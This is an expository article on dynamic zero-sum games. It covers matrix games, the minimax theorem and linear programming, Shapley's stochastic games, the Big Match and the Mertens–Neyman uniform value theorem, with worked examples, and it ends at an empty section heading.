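# Dynamic zero-sum games: pursuit and evasion, poker, adversarial control, and the computation of their equilibria

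## What a dynamic zero-sum game is, and what it means to solve one

A dynamic zero-sum game is a contest between two players over many moves, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Examples include chess, two-player poker and the pursuit of one vehicle by another. Engineers also use the model when there is no human opponent, by assuming that nature picks the circumstances worst for the decision-maker. Haugh and Wang (2014), in *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games*, put queues and multi-armed bandits (repeated choices among options of unknown worth) in the same class as pursuit and poker. The mathematical theory dates from the 1920s, when John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value, which is an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent from going any higher. Solving a game means finding that value and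 a strategy for each player that achieves it.

In a chase, the payoff is the time until capture. The evader is the maximiser, who wants the payoff high, and the pursuer is the minimiser, who wants it low. The state, meaning everything about the current situation that matters for future play, consists of the two positions, plus headings and speeds if the vehicles cannot turn or stop instantly. Each player's action at any instant is the direction it steers. In the simplest version, nothing is random and both players see the whole state.

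In a hand of two-player poker, either player can be the maximiser, and the payoff is the number of chips this player wins. The state consists of the cards and the bets so far. The player whose turn it is folds, calls or raises. The shuffle introduces chance. Each player sees the betting, the shared cards and their own cards, but not the opponent's.

The queue has one server and several classes of customer, some more costly to keep waiting than others. A controller, the minimiser, decides which class to serve next, and the payoff is the total cost of waiting. Nature, the maximiser, sets the arrival rate of each class and may change the rates as the queues grow. Customers then arrive at random at those rates. Both players see the queue lengths, which make up the state. A schedule that keeps the expected cost below some figure against the worst arrival rates also does so against the real ones,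 which no adversary chooses, provided they lie within the range allowed to nature.

### From many moves to one matrix

A strategy is a complete rule for what a player does in every situation. In a finite game, each player has finitely many strategies that involve no randomness, and could in principle choose one before play begins. The game then reduces to a single simultaneous choice. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, illustrates this with a guessing game. One player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3. The other guesses, hears "high", "low" or "correct" after each guess, and at the end pays the picker one unit per guess. The guesser has five strategies, leaving out the plainly bad ones, and the payments are as follows.

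| Card picked | Guess 1, then 2, then 3 | Guess 1, then 3, then 2 | Guess 2, then the right card | Guess 3, then 1, then 2 | Guess 3, then 2, then 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Such a table is a matrix game. The maximiser chooses a row $i$, the minimiser chooses a column $j$ without seeing the row, and the minimiser pays the entry $a_{ij}$. A picker who settles on one card can be sure of only 1, because some plan hits any given card at once. A guesser who starts with 2 never pays more than 2, and no other plan has so low a ceiling. These two figures are the lower and upper values of the game in unrandomised ("pure") strategies:

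$$\underline{v} = \max_i \min_j a_{ij}, \qquad \overline{v} = \min_j \max_i a_{ij}.$$

The lower value never exceeds the upper value. When they are equal, the matrix has a pure saddle point, an entry that is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. Both players can then announce their choices in advance without doing worse. Here the lower value is 1 and the upper value is 2, so there is no pure saddle point.

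Randomising closes it. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies; the opponent may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If the picker chooses cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, the expected payment is at least 9/5 against every column. If the guesser uses the three middle plans with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, it is exactly 9/5 against every row. So the game is worth 9/5. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, published, guarantees that the gap closes in this way for every finite matrix $A$. With $x$ for the maximiser's probabilities and $y$ for the minimiser's,

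$$\max_x \min_y x^{\top} A y \;=\; v \;=\; \min_y \max_x x^{\top} A y .$$

For a game with two rows and two columns the answer takes one line of algebra. Let the rows be $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, with no pure saddle point. Each player must then use both options, and will do so only if the opponent's mixture makes the two equally good. Setting the maximiser's payoff equal across the columns gives the probability $p$ of the first row; the same step across the rows gives the probability $q$ of the first column:

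$$p = \frac{d-c}{a-b-c+d}, \qquad q = \frac{d-b}{a-b-c+d}, \qquad v = \frac{ad-bc}{a-b-c+d}.$$

Haugh and Wang give a two-stage game as an example. They add the expected value of the next stage to each immediate payment, which reduces the opening move to the matrix with rows $(6, 2)$ and $(4, 8)$. The Shapley equation extends this step to longer games. The matrix has pure lower and upper values of 4 and 6, and the formula gives $p = 1/2$, $q = 3/4$ and $v = 5$.

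### The linear programme

Larger matrices need a computer, and the standard method is linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Suppose the maximiser has chosen the mixture $x$. The payoff against any mixture of columns is an average of the payoffs against the single columns, so it cannot fall below the smallest of them. The maximiser therefore needs to guard only against single columns:

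$$\text{maximise } u \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i a_{ij} \ge u \ \text{ for every column } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0 .$$

The minimiser's programme is to minimise $w$ subject to $\sum_j a_{ij} y_j \le w$ for every row $i$, with $y$ a probability distribution. Every linear programme has a related programme called its dual, and when both have feasible solutions their optimal values are equal. The maximiser's and minimiser's programmes are each other's duals, so $u = w$ at the optimum, which is the minimax theorem.

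The problem is simpler when every entry of the matrix is positive. Adding a constant to every payoff can ensure this, and it shifts the value by the same constant without changing the optimal strategies. Dividing the minimiser's constraints by $w$ and writing $q_j = y_j / w$ then turns the problem into maximising $\sum_j q_j$ subject to $\sum_j a_{ij} q_j \le 1$ and $q_j \ge 0$. In Haugh and Wang's matrix the solution is $q = (0.15, 0.05)$, which sums to 0.2. The value is therefore $1/0.2 = 5$, and multiplying $q$ by 5 recovers the mixture $(3/4, 1/4)$.

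The minimax theorem can be proved without linear programming. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, recommends a half-page proof by Loomis that works by induction on the size of the matrix. Let $u$ be the most the maximiser can guarantee with a mixture of rows, and $w$ the lowest ceiling the minimiser can guarantee with a mixture of columns, so $u \le w$. If every row and column gives the same payoff against the players' optimal mixtures, then $u = w$. Otherwise, some row earns strictly less than $w$ against the minimiser's mixture, or some column gives strictly more than $u$ against the maximiser's. The two cases are symmetric, so consider the row. Deleting it leaves a smaller game, which has a value $\bar{v}$ by the induction hypothesis, and $\bar{v} \le u$ because the maximiser has lost an option. If $\bar{v} < w$, the minimiser could add a little of the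 smaller game's optimal mixture to the old one. This would push every remaining row below $w$, and the deleted row would stay below $w$ if the amount added were small enough. That is impossible, because $w$ is the lowest ceiling the minimiser can guarantee. So $\bar{v} \ge w$, and since $\bar{v} \le u \le w$, it follows that $u = w$.

Deriving linear programming duality from the minimax theorem is subtler than the reverse. When George Dantzig described his new ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his minimax theorem. Dantzig's derivation of duality from the minimax theorem left one case open. Raghavan closes it with the lemma that a column that does equally well against every optimal strategy of the maximiser has positive probability in some optimal strategy of the minimiser. Von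 Stengel objects that this lemma is strong enough to prove duality directly, which makes the minimax theorem unnecessary, and gives a derivation that avoids the lemma.

Because of this link, progress on linear programmes carries over to games. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). One solution is an algorithm that solves linear programmes in a number of arithmetic steps polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints, however many digits the data have. The same bound now covers matrix games. The other solution bears on the simplex method, the classic algorithm, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region along its edges. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that some regions have corners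 that no short path of edges connects.

Even an algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the matrix can be impractical when the matrix is enormous. A plan fixes an action at every decision point, so the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decision points. Twenty decision points with two actions each give more than a million plans. Practical methods for dynamic games therefore avoid writing the matrix down.

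### What an equilibrium guarantees

A best response is a strategy that does best against one fixed strategy of the opponent. An equilibrium, also called a saddle point in zero-sum games, is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game, with any number of players, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, but equilibrium is a much stronger concept in two-player zero-sum games than in other games.

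Let $u(x, y)$ be the expected payoff to the maximiser, and suppose that $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are both equilibria. Since each strategy is a best response to its partner,

$$u(x_1,y_1) \le u(x_1,y_2) \le u(x_2,y_2) \le u(x_2,y_1) \le u(x_1,y_1).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Every equilibrium therefore gives the same payoff, the value, and the strategies are interchangeable, so $x_2$ with $y_1$ is also an equilibrium. A player can look for an equilibrium strategy without asking which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. This can fail in games that are not zero-sum. When two drivers meet on a road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but they will crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) explains that in general games the word "equilibrium" properly describes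 only a whole collection of strategies, one for each player.

The inequalities also imply that two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when each maximises its owner's worst-case payoff. *BL-WoLF*, a paper on learning zero-sum games with bounded losses, restates this standard theorem. An equilibrium strategy therefore secures at least the value against every opponent, including one who knows the strategy in advance. The guarantee holds on average, so a single hand of poker can still go badly. For a player in an unfavourable seat, where the value is negative, it only limits the expected loss. With three or more players, equilibrium strategies no longer carry this guarantee, and equilibria are no longer easy to compute. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) notes that even approximating an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for general games, including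 two-player games that are not zero-sum. This means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class for which theorists expect no efficient algorithm.

Equilibrium play does not seek out an opponent's weaknesses. Suppose that in Haugh and Wang's matrix the minimiser plays the columns with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. The first row then earns 4.4 and the second 5.6. The maximiser's equilibrium mixture, half and half, still earns 5, while a maximiser who noticed the error would switch to the second row and earn 5.6. Some errors do hurt the opponent even against equilibrium play. In the card game, a guesser who always tries 1, then 2, then 3 gives the equilibrium picker an average of 2 instead of 9/5. But a picker who knew the guesser's habit would choose card 3 every time and get 3. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on one learning algorithm for both open and hidden-information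 games, aptly describes equilibrium play as "perfect defence". A player who departs from it to exploit a weak opponent takes some risk, since the weakness may be a trap.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Computed strategies are usually only nearly optimal, so we need to measure how close they are. A pair of strategies is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. The exploitability of a single strategy is how much worse it does against a best response than the value of the game. In the example just given, a best response to the minimiser's mixture yields 5.6 in a game with value 5, so the mixture's exploitability is 0.6. The maximiser's half-and-half mixture has exploitability zero.

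Published figures for a pair of strategies need care, because papers combine the two players' numbers differently. Li and colleagues call the sum of what each player could gain by deviating NashConv, which is 0.6 here. *Student of Games* and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) average the two gains, which gives 0.3 here. Both measures are zero exactly at equilibrium.

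Exploitability is useful because it can be computed for a pair of strategies without knowing the value of the game. It requires only a best response to each strategy, and the value must lie between the two resulting payoffs. Finding a best response is a one-player problem, since the opponent's strategy is fixed, but it may still involve every situation that can arise in the game. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) deals with games too large for this by training an approximate best response instead, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the trained opponent wins 0.4 more than the value, the exploitability is at least 0.4, but an opponent that wins no more than the value may only have trained badly.

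### Three distinctions that decide the method

How much players need to randomize depends on whether they move in turns or at the same time. In chess, one player moves at each position, sees everything and can pick the best continuation, so working backwards from the end gives a pure saddle point. In the queue, nature and the controller choose at the same time, so each state is a small matrix game, which may have no solution without mixed strategies.

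In a game played in stages, the value of the present stage can be computed from the value of the next. A chase runs in continuous time and has no next stage, so the corresponding rule is a differential equation for the value. Continuous games also give each player infinitely many strategies, so the minimax theorem for finite matrices no longer applies. Raghavan gives the example of a game in which each player names a positive integer and whoever names the larger wins 1 from the other. Whatever probabilities one player assigns to the integers, the other can name a number so large that the first almost never exceeds it. The lower value is therefore −1 and the upper value is 1, even with mixed strategies. Results such as Ville's theorem guarantee a value when the strategy sets are compact (roughly, bounded and closed) and the payoff varies continuously with the choices. Conditions of this sort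 have to be established separately for pursuit games.

The situation may also be visible to both players or partly hidden, and this distinction changes the computation most. When everything is visible, the analyst can solve each state separately. In poker, a player must act the same way in all the situations they cannot tell apart, which game theorists group into information sets. How often a player should bet with a strong hand then depends on how often they bet with a weak one, because the opponent sees only the bet. Poker therefore calls for mixed strategies even though its players move in turns. Simultaneous moves are a mild form of hidden information, because they are equivalent to moving in turns when the second player cannot see the first player's move. A game can also combine these features. For example, a pursuer who cannot see the evader faces both continuous motion and hidden positions,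 and must steer using a probability distribution over the places where the evader might be.

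## Games played in stages on a visible state

In a game played in stages, a move can affect both the current payoff and the situation in which play continues, as when a controller serves one customer from a queue, a submarine gives away its position, or an inspector spends the night at the wrong site. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the standard model of such games. Solan and Vieille's retrospective *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

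A stochastic game, or Markov game, has a finite set of states and, in each state, a finite set of actions for each player. If the maximiser chooses $i$ and the minimiser chooses $j$ in state $s$, the minimiser pays the stage payoff $g(s,i,j)$, and the next state is $s'$ with transition probability $q(s' \mid s,i,j)$. Both players see the current state, choose at the same time, and then learn what the other did. The payoff of the whole game is the expected value of

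$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} g(s_t,i_t,j_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that a payment counts for $\gamma$ times as much if it comes one stage later.

In Shapley's own version, the game has a positive probability of stopping after every stage, whatever the players do, instead of a discount factor. If that probability is always $1-\gamma$, the expected total payoff is the same as the discounted one. The lecture notes *Shapley’s Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) show why the expected total is finite. If no stage payoff exceeds $M$ in absolute value and the probability of stopping is never below $c$, the expected total is at most $M + (1-c)M + (1-c)^2M + \dots = M/c$.

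A strategy may use the entire history of states and actions and may randomise afresh at every stage. By Kuhn's theorem (recalled in Renault, 2019, *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*), this gives a player exactly the same possibilities as drawing a complete plan at random before play begins. A Markov strategy uses only the current state and the stage number, and a stationary strategy uses only the current state.

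### Two stages, worked backwards

The opening matrix of Haugh and Wang's two-stage example came from a stochastic game with three states. Each state has its own payoff matrix:

$$R^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 15 \\ 10 & 12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{(3)} = \begin{pmatrix} -8 & -10 \\ 3 & -11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Play begins in state 1 and lasts two stages, without discounting. The second stage takes place in state 2 or state 3, and the first-stage actions determine the probability of state 2:

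$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.55 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last stage is an ordinary matrix game. The entry 10 is a pure saddle point of $R^{(2)}$, so state 2 is worth 10. The entry −10 is a pure saddle point of $R^{(3)}$, so state 3 is worth −10. At the first stage, each pair of actions therefore yields its immediate payment plus the expected worth of the state that follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 + 0.7(10) - 0.3(10) & 1 + 0.55(10) - 0.45(10) \\ 6 + 0.4(10) - 0.6(10) & 8 + 0.5(10) - 0.5(10) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

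This is the matrix solved earlier, with value 5 and optimal mixtures (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 1/4).

Players who looked only at $R^{(1)}$ would instead choose the second row, which has the higher payoff in both columns, and the first column, which is the minimiser's best reply to it. A maximiser who always played the second row would secure only 4 over the two stages, and a minimiser who always played the first column could lose 6. The maximiser should play the first row half the time because, although its immediate payoff is small, it gives a better chance of reaching state 2.

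The same procedure solves a game of any fixed length. Let $V_n(s)$ be the value of state $s$ with $n$ stages left, with $V_0 = 0$, and write "val" for the value of the matrix game whose entries follow it. Then

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \operatorname*{val}_{i,j}\Big[\, g(s,i,j) + \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid s,i,j)\, V_n(s') \Big].$$

Farina (2024), in the lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, points out that stationary strategies are typically not optimal in games of fixed length, because good play depends on how much time is left. For example, a team that trails with a minute to play takes risks it would avoid at the start. Haugh and Wang therefore include the stage number in the state, which makes a game of fixed length a special case of Shapley's model.

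### The Shapley equation and its proof

A game without a last stage gives backward calculation nowhere to start. Suppose, however, that the game has a value $v(s)$ from every state $s$. One stage later the players face the same kind of game again, discounted once, so the values should be consistent with each other:

$$v(s) = \operatorname*{val}_{i,j}\Big[\, g(s,i,j) + \gamma \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid s,i,j)\, v(s') \Big] \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

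This is the Shapley equation, a system with one equation for each state and the unknown values on both sides. Shapley proved that it has exactly one solution, that the solution is the value of the game, and that both players have optimal stationary strategies.

The proof uses the fact that if corresponding entries of two matrices $B$ and $C$ of the same shape differ by at most $D$, then their values also differ by at most $D$. A maximiser who plays an optimal mixture for $B$ in $C$ gets at least $\operatorname{val} B - D$ against every column. Hence $\operatorname{val} C \ge \operatorname{val} B - D$, and exchanging the matrices gives $\operatorname{val} B \ge \operatorname{val} C - D$.

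Now let $T$ be the operation that takes any list of numbers $v$, one for each state, and returns the right-hand side of the Shapley equation. Take two lists $v$ and $w$, and let $\lVert v - w\rVert$ be the largest difference between them in any state. The matrices that $T$ builds from them contain the same stage payoffs. Their entries differ only through $\gamma$ times an average of the differences $v(s') - w(s')$, which is at most $\gamma \lVert v-w \rVert$. By the fact about matrices,

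$$\lVert Tv - Tw \rVert \le \gamma\, \lVert v - w \rVert .$$

$T$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two points closer by a fixed factor. When $T$ is applied repeatedly to any starting list, each step is at most $\gamma$ times as long as the one before, so the lists converge to some $v^*$, and $Tv^* = v^*$. If $w^*$ were another solution, then $\lVert v^* - w^* \rVert = \lVert Tv^* - Tw^* \rVert \le \gamma \lVert v^* - w^* \rVert$, which is possible only if the two are equal, so the solution is unique.

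It remains to show that $v^*$ is what the players can secure. Let the maximiser use, in every state $s$, an optimal mixture of the matrix game that $v^*$ defines there. This is a stationary strategy. Whatever the minimiser does, and however the minimiser uses the past, at every stage

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, g_t + \gamma\, v^*(s_{t+1}) \;\big|\; \text{history up to stage } t \,\big] \;\ge\; v^*(s_t),$$

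where $g_t$ is the payoff at stage $t$. Multiply the inequality for stage $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$ and add up the first $n$ of them. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^{t-1} g_t\Big] \;\ge\; v^*(s_1) - \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}\big[v^*(s_{n+1})\big].$$

The last term vanishes as $n$ grows, so the maximiser secures $v^*(s_1)$. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the minimiser can hold the maximiser to that value. Each player therefore needs only one mixture per state, and remembering earlier play would not help against an opponent who also plays optimally.

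A game with a single active state shows the equation at work. A runner hides behind a wall, and a guard holds one snowball. At every stage the runner hides or runs, and the guard waits or throws. If the runner hides and the guard waits, nothing happens and play continues. If the runner runs while the guard waits, or the guard throws while the runner hides, the runner gets away and receives 1. If the guard throws as the runner runs, the game ends with no payment. Renault solves a game with this structure. Its value $x$ satisfies

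$$x = \operatorname{val}\begin{pmatrix} \gamma x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2-\gamma x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-\gamma}},$$

and the runner should hide with probability $x$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the value is 10/11 and the runner runs at one stage in eleven on average. At $\gamma = 1/2$ the value is $2-\sqrt{2}$. A matrix game with rational entries always has a rational value, so this irrational number already shows that solving a stochastic game takes more than one linear programme on its data.

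### Games that last until someone ends them

Discounting makes little sense in a chase, where the tenth minute counts as much as the first. The natural payoff is the undiscounted total up to a terminal state, where play stops and no further payoff accumulates. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the factor the proof relied on. Yu (2014), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning*, notes that the contraction property still holds if the game ends whatever the players do, but many games lack that guarantee.

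An example that Haugh and Wang take from Stephen Patek's thesis shows the difficulty. Every night a manufacturer dumps waste at one of ten sites and an inspector visits one of them. If they choose the same site, the inspector detects the dumping with a probability between 0.5 and 0.95, depending on how far each has moved since the night before. Detection on two successive nights puts the manufacturer out of business, and the payoff is the number of nights until then. An inspector who follows a deterministic schedule will never catch a manufacturer who knows it, but one who picks a site uniformly at random detects the dumping with probability at least 1/20 every night, so the game eventually ends whatever the manufacturer does.

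Patek and Bertsekas (1999), in *Stochastic shortest path games*, recovered Shapley's conclusions under two conditions. The minimiser must have a strategy that ends the game with certainty against every opponent. Any pair of strategies under which play might never end must give the minimiser an infinite total loss from at least one starting state. The game then has a finite value in every state, these values are the only solution of the Shapley equation with $\gamma = 1$, and both players have optimal stationary strategies.

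The conditions fit a pursuer whose loss grows with every minute, but Yu objects that they are too narrow for other games because they rule out any game in which the minimiser could gain without limit by prolonging play against a poor opponent. Yu's replacement conditions treat the players alike and lead to the same conclusions. Each player must have a stationary strategy that protects against infinite loss, and any pair of stationary strategies that might never end the game must give an infinite payoff, positive or negative, from some starting state. Even these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since they exclude a trivial game in which every payoff is zero and either player can stop.

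Without discounting, the theory can fail in several ways. In the snowball game with $\gamma = 1$, which Yu traces to Hugh Everett, the Shapley equation still has a single solution, $x = 1$, and this is the value. A runner who runs with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each stage escapes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, because a throw hits only if the runner runs at that stage, and if the guard never throws, the runner eventually escapes. But no strategy guarantees the runner exactly 1. If the runner always hides, the guard can wait forever and the payoff is 0. If the runner might run at some stage, a guard who waits until then and throws has a chance of a hit.

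In other games the equation may not determine the value. Suppose that a single player, who wants to keep costs low, can either stop at a cost of 1 or wait at no cost. The equation becomes $x = \min(1, x)$, and every number up to 1 solves it. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) studies one-player problems whose cycles may have zero or negative cost. In these problems the optimal cost may not satisfy the equation, and a strategy that never finishes may be optimal.

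### The long run and the Big Match

A queue may run for years with no natural end and no reason to discount future payoffs, so the relevant payoff is the average per stage over a long period. To compare it with discounted payoffs, write $\lambda = 1 - \gamma$ and multiply the discounted sum by $\lambda$. The stage weights then add up to 1, making the payoff a weighted average, and a small $\lambda$ means patient players. Let $v_\lambda$ be the value of this discounted game and $v_n$ the value of the game whose payoff is the plain average over $n$ stages.

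Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that $v_\lambda$ converges as $\lambda$ goes to 0 and that, as $n$ grows, $v_n$ converges to the same limit. As Renault explains, their argument starts from the fact that finitely many polynomial inequalities describe the optimal stationary strategies and the values. It follows that, for small $\lambda$, $v_\lambda$ is a convergent series in some fractional power of $\lambda$. Such a series cannot oscillate as $\lambda$ shrinks, so $v_\lambda$ has a limit. In the snowball game the power is the square root, as the formula shows.

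This settles what a long game is worth to players who know exactly how long it is, but not whether they can play well without knowing its length. In one-player problems, David Blackwell proved in 1962 that a single unrandomised stationary strategy is optimal for every sufficiently small $\lambda$. The Big Match, a game that Dean Gillette introduced in 1957, shows why the question is harder with two players.

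Every day the minimiser writes down 0 or 1 and the maximiser tries to guess it. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. The game continues as long as the maximiser guesses 0. The first time the maximiser guesses 1, that day's score repeats for ever.

$$\begin{array}{l|cc} & \text{writes 1} & \text{writes 0} \\ \hline \text{guesses 1} & 1 \text{ for ever} & 0 \text{ for ever} \\ \text{guesses 0} & 0 \text{ today} & 1 \text{ today} \end{array}$$

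The value is 1/2 for every discount factor and every fixed length. The minimiser can hold the maximiser to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin each day. In the discounted game, solving the two-by-two matrix shows that the maximiser should guess 1 with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ every day. For $\lambda = 0.01$, the maximiser guesses 1 on average once in 101 days, which suits a game whose effective length is about 100 days. But if the game lasts 10,000 days and the minimiser always writes 0, this strategy scores for about 100 days on average and then gets nothing, so its average payoff is about 0.01 per day.

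No stationary strategy avoids this. If the maximiser guesses 1 with any fixed positive probability, a minimiser who always writes 0 will eventually freeze the score at 0. If the maximiser never guesses 1, a minimiser who always writes 1 wins every day. Letting the probability depend on the date does not help. Let $p_t$ be the probability of guessing 1 on day $t$ if the game is still open. If the sum of the $p_t$ is infinite, always writing 0 freezes the score at 0 with certainty. If the sum is finite, the minimiser can write 0 until the remaining probabilities add up to less than $\varepsilon$, and then write 1 for ever. The maximiser's long-run average is then at most $\varepsilon$.

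David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a way out in 1968 by letting the maximiser react to the opponent's record. Renault gives a strategy of this type. Fix a whole number $M$, and let $m$ be the number of 0s minus the number of 1s that the minimiser has written so far. On each day the maximiser guesses 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

If the minimiser has mostly written 0, the maximiser has been scoring well, $m$ is large, and the risky guess is rare. If the minimiser has mostly written 1, the maximiser has been scoring badly, but a guess of 1 is likely to be right, and the formula makes it more frequent. When $m$ falls to $-M$ the maximiser guesses 1 for certain. Against every opponent, the expected average over $N$ days is at least

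$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)} - \frac{M}{2N}.$$

With $M = 99$, this is 0.495 minus a term that tends to zero, and the maximiser can bring the guarantee arbitrarily close to 1/2 by choosing $M$ large enough.

The square in the formula is exactly what makes the proof work. Credit the maximiser with 1/2 on each day that the game is open, and with the frozen score afterwards. The claim is that the expected credit on any day is at least $M/(2(M+1))$. On the first day the maximiser guesses 1 with probability $1/(M+1)^2$. If the minimiser writes 0, the game either freezes at 0 or continues as if $M$ were one larger. If the minimiser writes 1, it either freezes at 1 or continues as if $M$ were one smaller. Assuming the claim for one day fewer, the two cases give

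$$\frac{M(M+2)}{(M+1)^2}\cdot\frac{M+1}{2(M+2)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{(M+1)^2} + \frac{M(M+2)}{(M+1)^2}\cdot\frac{M-1}{2M},$$

and both equal $M/(2(M+1))$. The real score can lag behind the credit only a little, because while the game is open the 1s never outnumber the 0s by more than $M$. That accounts for the term $M/(2N)$.

This strategy must remember $m$, which can take more and more values as play goes on. In *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) proved that in every stochastic game, a number of memory states proportional to $\log n$ suffices for near-optimal play over the first $n$ stages, even if the opponent can see which memory state the player is in. The memory must be updated at random. In the Big Match, a deterministic update rule that ignores the date requires a number of memory states proportional to $n$, and a fixed,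 finite memory that the opponent can see guarantees nothing above 0. The same three researchers had earlier shown that a finite memory is enough in the Big Match if the player can hide it and knows the date.

### The Mertens–Neyman theorem

The Big Match strategy comes close to 1/2 in every long game without knowing the game's length. A game has uniform value $v$ if both players have strategies of this kind, meaning that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, each player has one strategy that secures $v$ to within $\varepsilon$ in all games of more than some number $N$ of stages. If the uniform value exists, it equals the common limit of $v_n$ and $v_\lambda$.

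Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that a uniform value always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Until then the result had been known only for special classes, which their announcement *Stochastic games have a value* (1982) lists. These classes include games in which the players move in turns, games in which play keeps returning to every state, and Kohlberg's extension of the Big Match to all games with a single state that play can leave for good. Hansen and colleagues note that stationary strategies are good enough in the first two classes.

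In the general strategy, the maximiser plays at each stage the optimal stationary strategy for a fictitious discount rate $\lambda_t$. The maximiser lowers $\lambda_t$ after a payoff above the current value, to play for the long run, and raises it after a poor payoff, to seek quicker returns. The Big Match strategy has this form, since guessing 1 with probability $1/k^2$ is optimal discounted play for $\lambda = 1/(k^2-1)$. The proof shows that the value at the current state and current $\lambda_t$, less a small correction, never falls in expectation. This requires that $v_\lambda$ not change too fast as $\lambda$ shifts, which Bewley and Kohlberg's series guarantees.

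The guarantee covers averages that begin at the first stage. *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) uses the Big Match as a counterexample to show that it does not extend to more general ways of weighting the stages, such as an average that may start at any later stage. The guarantee does extend in this way for well-behaved one-player problems.

### Formulas for the value, and games without one

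The Shapley equation ties the values of all states together. In 2019 Luc Attia and Miquel Oliu-Barton found a separate equation for each. Consider a pair of unrandomised stationary strategies. The discounted payoff from a given state solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio $A/B$ of two determinants, with $B$ positive. Now build a matrix with one row for each such strategy of the maximiser, one column for each of the minimiser, and entries $A - zB$. The value of the state is the only number $z$ for which this matrix game has value 0. For the snowball game the matrix is

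$$\begin{pmatrix} -\lambda z & 1-z \\ 1-z & -z \end{pmatrix},$$

and its value is 0 when $\lambda z^2 = (1-z)^2$, which gives $z = 1/(1+\sqrt{\lambda})$ as before. Letting $\lambda$ shrink to 0 leads to a similar characterisation of the long-run value. The formula has a price in size, since 20 states with two actions each already produce more than a million rows.

If the action sets are infinite, $v_\lambda$ may have no limit as $\lambda$ falls to 0. Renault gives an example with four states, simplified from one by Bruno Ziliotto. In a state that pays 0 per stage, the maximiser chooses a number $\alpha$. With probability $\alpha$ play moves to a state that pays 1, and with probability $\alpha^2$ it gets stuck at 0 for ever. In the state that pays 1, the minimiser faces the same choice with 0 and 1 swapped. For both players the ideal choice is close to $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The minimiser may choose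 any number from 0 to 1/2, but the maximiser may choose only powers of 1/4. When $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is a power of 1/4, such as 1/16, the value is close to 1/2 for small $\lambda$. When $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is twice a power of 1/4, such as 1/8, the value is at most about 4/9. The value therefore keeps oscillating as $\lambda$ falls to 0. Jérôme Bolte, Stéphane Gaubert and Guillaume Vigeral proved that the limit does exist for some classes of games whose data can be described by finitely many polynomial inequalities, which is not possible for the set of powers of 1/4.

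Laraki and Sorin note in their survey *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games* that the uniform value can fail to exist when the players do not observe each other's actions, or when each has private information. The Big Match is an example of the first case if the maximiser never learns what the minimiser wrote. For any fixed number of days the value is still 1/2, because the optimal strategy for a known length uses only the date. But a maximiser who does not know the length cannot react to the minimiser's past choices, and strategies that depend on the date alone guarantee no more than 0.

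## Computing the value of a stage game, and how hard it is

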